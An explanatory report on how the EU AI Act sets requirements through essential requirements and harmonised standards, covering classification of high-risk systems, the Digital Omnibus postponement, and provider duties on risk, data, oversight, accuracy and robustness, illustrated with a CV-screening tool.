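# Specifying AI System Requirements through Legislation and Harmonised Technical Standards

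## Laws, standards and AI systems: the background

Specifying an AI system by law means setting rules, enforceable by public authorities, on which properties the system must have before a company may sell or use it. Engineers routinely write specifications for their own products, but a legal specification binds every company in a market, and a company that falls short of it can face a fine or have to take its product off sale. The fullest attempt so far is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It is the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

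The EU AI Act bans a few practices outright and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. These requirements cover data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but they include no error rates or test procedures. Private standards organisations are writing those at the European Commission's request. European lawmakers have divided the work this way for ordinary goods such as toys since the late 1980s.

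### The New Approach of 1985

Before 1985, European product laws set out all technical and administrative requirements in their own text. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a European Commission handbook excerpted by the Slovenian certification body SIQ, calls this the "Old Approach". It produced a separate, highly technical directive for each product, while remaining differences between national rules kept goods from crossing borders. The member states' governments accepted that these national rules pursued equally valid aims by different techniques, so they looked for a way to agree on the aims in law and settle the techniques elsewhere.

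Their answer stands in the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), which rests on four principles:

1. Legislators harmonise only the essential safety requirements, or other requirements in the general interest, and a product that meets them may circulate freely.
2. Standards organisations draw up the technical specifications, taking account of the current state of technology.
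3. These specifications remain voluntary.
4. National authorities must nevertheless presume that a product made to the harmonised standards meets the essential requirements.

Much of the later argument about standards comes from the tension between the third and fourth principles. A producer may ignore the standard, but must then prove by other means that the product meets the law. Under the 1985 scheme, this required an attestation from an independent body, even if the producer had departed from the standard because the product's design was new.

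The governments also said that the essential requirements in the legislation had to be precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let certification bodies certify products against them straight away, "in the absence of standards". The governments kept responsibility for safety, though they generally replaced checks before sale with spot checks afterwards. An authority that found a dangerous product could still withdraw it even if it had a certificate, and had to tell the Commission whether the fault lay in the product, the producer's application of the standard, or the standard itself.

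The AI Act takes over the vocabulary of this scheme. An essential requirement is a general goal that a law sets for a product, without technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request in support of a law. It has legal effect only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) stress in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself. After publication, the presumption of conformity applies, which means that authorities must assume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

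The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as moving the burden of proof onto public authorities, who must disprove conformity. Bisconti and Galisai describe a more modest benefit, in which the company still has to comply but can show this more easily, because it can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. On both accounts, an authority can rebut the presumption.

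In 2008 the Union built the New Legislative Framework around this core. One act set rules for accrediting the bodies that test products and general principles for the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. Another gave lawmakers model provisions to copy into later product laws. The European Parliament noted at the time that the first specific directive to follow the framework concerned toys.

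### One product from law to shop

The European Union's Toy Safety Directive, *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), covers products for play by children under 14. Its general rule is that toys must not endanger the safety or health of users or third parties when used as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A manufacturer that sells a small plastic figure inside a chocolate egg, for example, can hardly argue that a child should not have chewed the figure, since chewing is foreseeable. An annex adds particular requirements. Toys inside food must have their own packaging, of a size that nobody can swallow or inhale, but the clause gives no measurement.

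The European Commission's *Toy safety* page refers manufacturers to the work of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for the technical detail. It also describes two ways to show that a toy complies. The manufacturer can check the toy itself against the harmonised standards, or submit it to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such examinations. In both cases the manufacturer then signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and keeps the technical file for ten years. Importers must make sure the manufacturer has done all this before they put the toy on the market. If the toy later turns out not to comply, the manufacturer must bring it into line, withdraw it or recall it, as the case requires.

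Lawmakers write some limits into the law itself instead of leaving them to the standards bodies. The toy directive, for example, sets limits for 19 "heavy elements" such as mercury and cadmium, and bans 55 allergenic fragrances. Lawmakers do this when they care enough about a figure and can agree on it.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which will replace the directive from 1 August 2030, cites a Commission evaluation that found the old rules generally effective in protecting children. The evaluation also found that many non-compliant and unsafe toys remain on the market. A CE marking is in most cases the manufacturer's own statement, and its reliability depends on somebody checking it. Under the new regulation, a manufacturer that has applied standards covering all the relevant safety requirements checks its own toy. If such standards do not exist,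 or the manufacturer has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine the toy.

Toys that contain AI must also comply with the AI Act, so the legislators put no special rules on AI hazards into the toy regulation.

### Who does what under the AI Act

The legislator is the European Parliament together with the Council, in which the national governments sit. Parliament and the Council adopt laws that the Commission proposes, so they decided the wording of the AI Act's requirements.

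The Commission then sends the standards organisations a standardisation request, its formal order to write standards for a law. Its staff attend the drafting meetings but do not write the text, and the Commission reviews the finished standard before publishing the reference. Where standards are missing or inadequate, it may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Since July 2026 it has also had sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

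CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its members are experts from industry, civil society and universities, who join through their national standards bodies. Conformity assessments are checks made before an AI system is sold. Notified bodies carry them out when the law requires an outside examiner, and each body may assess only the types of AI system for which a state has designated it. Market surveillance authorities are national offices that check systems already on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

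If a company contests a fine imposed by the AI Office, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. A national judge may have to authorise an inspection of a company's premises. The judge examines whether the measure is arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

The duties fall mainly on companies and public bodies in two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For example, a firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer. Providers have different and heavier duties than deployers.

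### The timetable and its postponement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament's staff updated in October 2026.

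| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A further prohibition, on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
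| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but less than four weeks before that date the Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months. The legislators argued that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date would have raised compliance costs without justification. By October 2026 one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers, had been published. The European Parliament's researchers list the others as still in development.

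Postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements fits poorly with the New Approach. In 1985 the governments wanted requirements that a certification body could apply without any standard. Under that design, a late standard inconveniences companies but does not justify suspending the law, because an outside examiner can apply the requirements directly. For AI, the examiners were late too. The legislators cite the slow build-up of conformity assessment at national level as well as the missing standards. Even so, they were unwilling to let the requirements start without standards that are legally voluntary, which amounts to an admission that the requirements are hard to apply from the text of the Act alone.

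The delay also lets some systems stay outside the high-risk rules after they take effect. A high-risk system first put on the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A company with a finished product therefore has some reason to launch it before December 2027 and change it little afterwards. Defenders of the postponement can answer that early enforcement without standards would have led to different interpretations in 27 countries, which was one of the legislators' worries. Nobody can yet know how much companies will use the exemption.

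### Binding the company, shaping the model

The toy directive places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, not on the toy itself. The AI Act works the same way, which is easy to forget because developers also speak of the requirements they build into a model. When a developer wants a language model to refuse certain requests, it sets a training objective, a numerical target towards which training adjusts the model's internal parameters. The objective shapes what the model tends to do. A legal requirement does not by itself change the model, but binds a company, which then chooses how to comply.

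The prohibition that starts in December 2026 shows the difference. A provider may not market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators list possible safeguards. One is "refusal training", or training the model to decline such requests. Others, such as output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, leave the model unchanged. A provider might satisfy the law with filters alone, if they work well enough. The legislators also state that the ban should not stop anyone from developing the technical capability to generate images.

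A provider may train its model to refuse to produce such material and still break the law, because its safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must do so even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways that don't involve significant technical modification. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of producing such material, so a provider and a deployer can have different duties for the same model. An authority investigating the provider has to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and the training objective is at most evidence on that question.

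## How the law sorts AI systems into categories

A provider's duties under the AI Act depend on the category of its system. The category depends mainly on the intended purpose, the use for which the provider says the system is meant, and much less on the technology inside. Software that infers emotions from faces, for example, is illegal at work and in schools, except for medical and safety reasons, and is generally high-risk elsewhere. A provider can find the right category by answering six questions in order:

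1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. Is the practice banned?
3. Is the system a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself?
4. Is its intended purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses?
5. If so, does an exemption apply?
6. Must the provider or deployer tell people that AI is involved?

The fullest guide to which AI systems count as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months after its 2 February deadline. The delay helped speed the Digital Omnibus through the legislature, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a news report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the law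 firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are likely to follow them. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. No final text appears to have been published by October 2026, so the Commission may still change its examples.

### AI systems and banned practices

Under the Act's definition, an AI system runs on a machine, has some autonomy, and works out from its input how to produce a result, for example a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. It may adapt after release but need not. The European Commission concludes that some software that automates decisions falls outside the Act. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants alphabetically, for example, follows a rule that a person wrote and does not infer how to generate its output.

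Suppose a firm sells employers a CV-screening tool that it trained on past hiring data. The tool compares each CV with the job description, then scores the applicants and ranks them from best to worst. A recruiter sees the ranking and can overrule it. The tool is an AI system because it infers its scores from patterns in the data.

Article 5 bans certain practices whatever safeguards a company adds. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, these include manipulative or exploitative techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most live biometric identification by law enforcement in public places. The Omnibus added its ban on intimate imagery to the same article. If a system falls under both a ban and a high-risk use, the ban prevails. Most systems that are exempt from a ban are high-risk. For instance, police may use live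 face recognition to search for a missing person, but the system they use is then high-risk.

None of the bans covers a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. That could change if a firm using the tool also scored applicants' enthusiasm from their facial expressions in video interviews. The ban on inferring emotions covers the workplace, which the European Commission interprets broadly enough to include virtual spaces.

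### Safety components of regulated products

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

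The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The original Act covered any component that fulfilled a safety function, or whose failure endangered people or property, but it did not define "safety function". EU legislators feared that this vagueness would put too many systems in the high-risk category. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. AI also does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product.

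A lift might have two AI systems. One uses a camera to detect a person in the doorway and stops the doors from closing. Its provider intends it to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component. The other predicts when people will arrive and sends empty cars to the ground floor, which makes the service more efficient but does not protect anyone.

However, the legislators kept the other half of the old definition, under which a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. If a fault in the dispatching software could move the car while the doors were open, that software would be a safety component. The provider writes its own statement of purpose, but that statement does not determine whether a fault would hurt someone. The narrowing is therefore smaller than the list of excluded functions suggests.

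The Omnibus also excluded AI from the high-risk category in Article 6(1) if the product containing it needs an outside assessor only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The legislators have moved the machinery law to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk, but the detailed requirements for it will be in the machinery rules. The Commission must add them there, with effect by 2 August 2028.

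### The list of high-risk uses

The CV tool belongs to no regulated product, so its category turns on Annex III. This annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area are high-risk, and the European Commission's examples show how fine the distinctions are. Police software that tracks a fugitive by comparing his gait with a stored profile counts as biometric identification, but software that looks for a number plate or a red scarf does not, because neither is biometric data. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but scoring companies from their balance sheets is not.

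In employment, the list includes AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Commission justifies this by the employer's power over applicants and the effect of hiring decisions on people's livelihoods. It reads "evaluate" broadly, to include AI that appreciably influences a hiring decision without settling it. One of the Commission's examples, almost identical to the CV tool, compares CVs with job descriptions and produces rankings such as a "top 5", which recruiters can override. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because recruiters use the rankings as a primary input.

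The recruiter's power to overrule the CV tool does not help the firm either. The Commission argues that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it has no effect on whether the use is on the list. The Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. If human involvement could take a use off the list, almost any vendor could escape the rules by putting a person at the end of the process, even one who never looked below the top of the ranking.

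The Commission leaves off the list software that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, and advertising that presents the employer as a good place to work without mentioning a vacancy. It also leaves out job advertisements that AI places according to a website's content, if every visitor can see them. Targeted job advertising on social media is included because it determines who learns of the vacancy.

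### The exemption and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the list, but only if they meet one of four conditions. The table pairs each condition with examples adapted from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the decision |
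| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing anonymised records of past hiring | Proposing a new assessment from criteria inferred from past decisions |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

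The exemption covers only uses listed in Annex III, not AI in regulated products. The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low, but the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. A system that materially influences the outcome of a decision cannot qualify. The degree of human involvement matters here, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

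A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement about them. The Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether recruiters are departing from their company's usual hiring decisions. The system might qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns in decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

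The CV tool cannot be exempted from the high-risk category, for two reasons. Its score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, not just preparation for one. The tool also profiles applicants, because it uses personal data to judge how well a particular person would do a job. The profiling problem is harder for the firm to avoid, because a system that profiles people is high-risk however little weight the recruiter gives to the score.

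### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 imposes four duties of disclosure, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains with examples:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Standard editing help, such as colour correction, is an exception.
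- Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. A shop that estimates customers' ages from their faces, for example, needs a notice at the entrance.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The last of these duties has some exceptions.

A system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, as is often the case with emotion recognition. Article 50 contains the only special rules for an ordinary chatbot whose provider has properly excluded high-risk uses. The CV tool reads documents and does not interact with applicants, so it does not have to identify itself to them as an AI system. If the firm added a chatbot that asked applicants about their notice period, the tool would have to do so, and it would remain high-risk.

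Most AI systems fall into none of these categories. Their providers and deployers still have to support the AI literacy of their staff, but since the Omnibus they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. General-purpose models have separate rules that depend on what a model can do.

### The CV tool without its scores

Suppose the firm removes the scoring, so that the system extracts education, work history and skills from each CV and stores them in a database the recruiter can search. The firm still sells it for recruitment, so its use remains on the list. But the European Commission gives a nearly identical system as an example of an exempt one, because organising the information does not materially affect who is selected. The Commission's draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, which looks like a mistake, though either condition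 would be enough for the exemption.

This result depends on details of the design. If the search function returned applicants in order of their fit for the vacancy, it would reintroduce the ranking. The firm also could not avoid this by selling the database and the scoring as separate modules, because the Commission treats AI components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, even if some of them would be exempt on their own.

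If jobseekers used the same matching software to rank vacancies for themselves, it would fall outside the list altogether, even though it would still compare people with jobs. The Commission reasons that the candidate controls the software and uses it outside the employer's selection process.

### Who decides, and who can change the list

The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and no authority has to approve the result. If it relies on the exemption, it must document four things:

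- the system's intended purpose
- why its use is on the list
- which condition for the exemption applies, and why
- why the system does not perform profiling

The provider must give this assessment to a market surveillance authority on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed two items from the registration form, but EU legislators kept the registration requirement because they regard it as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Commission encourages deployers to look up a system in the database before buying it.

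Authorities may check the classification, demand correction and impose penalties if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the duty to document and register an exemption applies only to systems whose use is on the list. In a doubtful case, a firm can therefore avoid this duty by describing its product so narrowly that its use seems to fall outside the list. An authority then has to find the system by other means, such as a complaint or its own market checks.

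The Commission can change the list through a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would need new legislation. The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection. It can change the conditions for the exemption too. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and the Commission must review the list every year.

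### Chatbots and agents

The intended purpose of a CV tool is easy to establish from its sales brochure. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because an employer can paste CVs into it and ask for a ranking even if the provider never mentioned recruitment. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal, might start ranking applicants because a manager asked it to fill a vacancy. The provider must classify the system before release, so intended purpose is arguably a poor basis for sorting chatbots and agents.

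The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

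The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could bring in providers and deployers of chatbots and agents. The objection has some force because the statutory definition refers to what the provider specifies, and the Commission is treating a failure to exclude a use as if the provider had specified it. The Court of Justice might not accept that reading. But without it, a provider could advertise a system for every kind of office work, leave recruitment unmentioned and avoid the high-risk rules. A provider that does not want the high-risk duties can also avoid them fairly easily by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials.

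An employer might ignore the exclusion and rank applicants with the chatbot anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then be responsible for a system that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its AI suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but a supplier that had forbidden the use would have little apparent reason to sign. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether pasting CVs into a chatbot is enough to change its purpose.

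The Commission's draft extends the rule on separate modules to agents. Agents that work together through linked actions serving a high-risk purpose count as one high-risk system. For example, a vendor could not escape the rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist. The draft is less clear about harmless parts of such a chain. One passage keeps the exemption open to procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision, such as an agent that only books interview rooms. Another appears to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic system. The Commission would need to reconcile the two passages in the final text.

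Sorting systems by capability instead would avoid the guesswork about purpose, but if a model could rank job applicants, every product built on it would carry the full set of high-risk duties, even one that only summarises meeting notes. Sorting by purpose confines those duties to uses that can deprive someone of a job or a loan. It works reasonably well for agents that one company assembles and sells, since that company has to describe what its product does. It is harder to apply when an employer connects tools from several suppliers, each sold for a lawful purpose that clearly excludes recruitment. The employer may then have become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it, and none of the suppliers would have had a reason to register anything.

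## What the law requires and what it leaves open

The CV tool is a high-risk system, so from December 2027 its provider must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Some of these requirements are concrete enough for anyone to check. Others depend on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", which somebody has to interpret for a CV tool before anyone can tell whether it complies.

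### Risk management and data

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The European Commission's online guide to the Act gives the current wording on its *Article 9* page. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update its analysis with data gathered after the sale. It must reduce the risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers. The provider must ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

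The clause does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider makes it first, and an authority may disagree later. An obvious risk is that the CV tool rejects qualified people, perhaps more often in one group than another. The firm must look for this risk and design against it. But the Act does not settle whether the firm may sell a tool that rejects one qualified applicant in twenty, or one in five.

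The phrase about technical feasibility also leaves the role of cost unclear. Suppose the firm could halve the number of overlooked applicants by paying experts to reassess a million old CVs. This is technically feasible, but it might cost more than the product earns. Elsewhere, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate, which suggests that cost matters. While the Act was still being drafted, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's test was unworkable and that judgements of acceptability should consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits. The draft required "any" remaining risk to be acceptable, whereas the final text refers to the "relevant" remaining risk, and neither mentions cost. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains the Act's controls through the principles of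 precaution and proportionality. Precaution would favour reassessing the CVs, while proportionality would let the firm take the expense into account.

Article 9 is firmer about testing, requiring the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", meaning pass marks expressed as rates. The firm therefore cannot run its tool, see that it finds 70% of qualified applicants, and then set 70% as the target. But the pass mark only has to be "appropriate" to the intended purpose.

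Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate" measures against them. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use "to the extent required by the intended purpose". A firm that trained a hiring tool on records from Dutch banks cannot ignore the differences between the two settings when it sells the tool to Spanish hospitals, but it has to decide for itself how many Spanish CVs are enough.

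Hiring records also make it unclear what counts as an error. A record may correctly state that a manager rejected an applicant, even if the rejection was a mistake. The data meet the requirement if "free of errors" refers only to the record, but if it refers to the decision, the firm would have to re-examine years of other people's judgements.

To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The Digital Omnibus moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The permission applies only where the use is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes one of JTC21's working groups, explains that the committee did not standardise this permission because it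 is conditional and not a requirement, and because the committee had neither earlier work to build on nor a way to standardise "strictly necessary".

### Documents, logs and human oversight

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the accuracy metrics, why they suit the system, and how accurate the system is for specific groups of people. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form. An authority can quickly check that the file contains a justification for the metrics, but deciding whether the justification is sound takes much longer.

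Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, with a degree of traceability "appropriate" to its purpose. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched. It gives no such list for the CV tool. The firm must let employers record events that help to identify risks, but it decides whether those include every score or each time a recruiter overruled the ranking. If the tool does not record overrulings, the logs cannot be used later to check whether recruiters disagreed with it.

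Article 13 requires the firm to give the employers who deploy its tool instructions for use that state, among other things, the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. The tool must also be "sufficiently transparent" for employers to interpret its output. That could mean a score of 82 with a page of explanation, or a breakdown of how much each job and qualification contributed to the score.

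Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively". The person overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The rule for biometric identification is again firmer, and generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

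A recruiter who can overrule a CV-screening tool has one of the powers that Article 14 requires. But if 1,000 people apply and she has time to read only 20 CVs, she will probably read the 20 that the tool ranks highest. The Act does not specify how many low-ranked CVs she should sample, and it is unclear whether a warning on the screen is enough to keep her aware of automation bias.

### What counts as accurate enough

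Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Engineers use "accuracy" for the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission's order to the standards bodies defines it more broadly, as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. A provider therefore has to choose both how to measure accuracy and what level is sufficient.

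*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps of an ordinary performance evaluation with the Act's accuracy and documentation duties, using software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, as its example. It begins with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that software that labelled every mole harmless could score about as well across the whole population.

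Recruitment has the same difficulty. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and an employer compares two screening tools with a useless program that rejects everyone:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 25 | 60 | 0 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of correct predictions) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Precision (share of the shortlist that is suitable) | 60% | 32% | undefined |
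| Recall (share of suitable applicants found) | 75% | 95% | 0% |
| F-score, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0 |
| F-score, β = 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0 |

The F-score combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The useless program has higher plain accuracy than tool B, even though tool B finds 19 of the 20 suitable people. Tool A has the better F-score when β is 1, but tool B does when β is 3, because a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. An employer with little time for interviews would prefer A, while a suitable applicant has a better chance with B. The legal term "appropriate" is compatible with either tool.

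Choosing the metrics and deciding how to balance them are two of the four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify. They note that a combined score such as the F-score makes it harder for an outsider to see which errors the developer tolerated, so reporting the metrics separately is more transparent. The Act explicitly requires separate accuracy figures for specific groups of people, but not for different metrics.

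The provider must also choose how to measure. The test data should represent the people the system will be used on, and developers often keep the proportions of certain groups the same in the training and test data. If they do this separately for sex and ethnicity, the test set may still contain too few Black women to show whether the system performs badly for them.

The last choice is the pass mark. A provider could base it on how well people do the same job, but would have to decide between the average performer and the best. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but a less accurate one may be enough to supplement visits to a general practitioner.

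Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed concepts and did not test a system or ask providers how they make these choices. Melanoma is also an easier case than hiring, because experts can label each image with the right answer. Nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed, so a real firm could only estimate the table's figure of 20 suitable people. The researchers propose no pass mark because they think uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. They want providers to document both their numbers and the value judgements behind them.

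### Robust against what

Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act is more specific about cybersecurity and names several attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. The Omnibus added that a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

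*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the general idea of robustness with questions that an engineer can test. It reviews definitions from several fields and finds that they share the idea of stable performance, which is too abstract to use. A provider first has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, and then which changes in the input the system must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

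They illustrate this with two published studies that both used neural networks to detect disease in medical images:

- For kidney cancer, researchers attacked the network with images altered to mislead it. They used six kinds of attack at three strengths each, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.
- For tuberculosis, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays as well, to see whether it worked on a different population.

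Both groups also measured how well the network separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change. A network could pass either test and fail the other, even though both are called "robustness".

For the CV tool, the firm might decide that the shortlist must stay stable, or only the scores. A one-point change in a score is harmless in the middle of the ranking, but it can move an applicant from fifth place to sixth when the recruiter reads only five CVs. The firm must also choose which changes to test, such as a different page layout, a CV translated from Polish, or keywords that an applicant has hidden in white text. Hidden keywords are an attempt to manipulate the tool, so they also fall under cybersecurity. The Act requires the firm to address robustness, but it does not specify which of these tests to run.

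Two examples, both from medical imaging, can show that tests differ but not how much they differ across the Act's high-risk uses. The researchers' own interests may also explain some of the difference, since a hospital might well want both tests. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with specific ones for each domain beneath them, plus a repository of recommended methods that providers can help update. Nobody has tried this yet. Providers would have fewer choices to make, but many more committees would be needed to make those choices for them.

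### Counting the requirements

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe the high-risk requirements as addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, counted how many of the requirements address such risks directly. They split Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations, using an international standard on how engineers write requirements, and treated each "shall" as a separate candidate. Of the resulting 111 candidates, they removed 24 that were permissions, duties of the Commission or other bodies, or introductory statements, which left 87.

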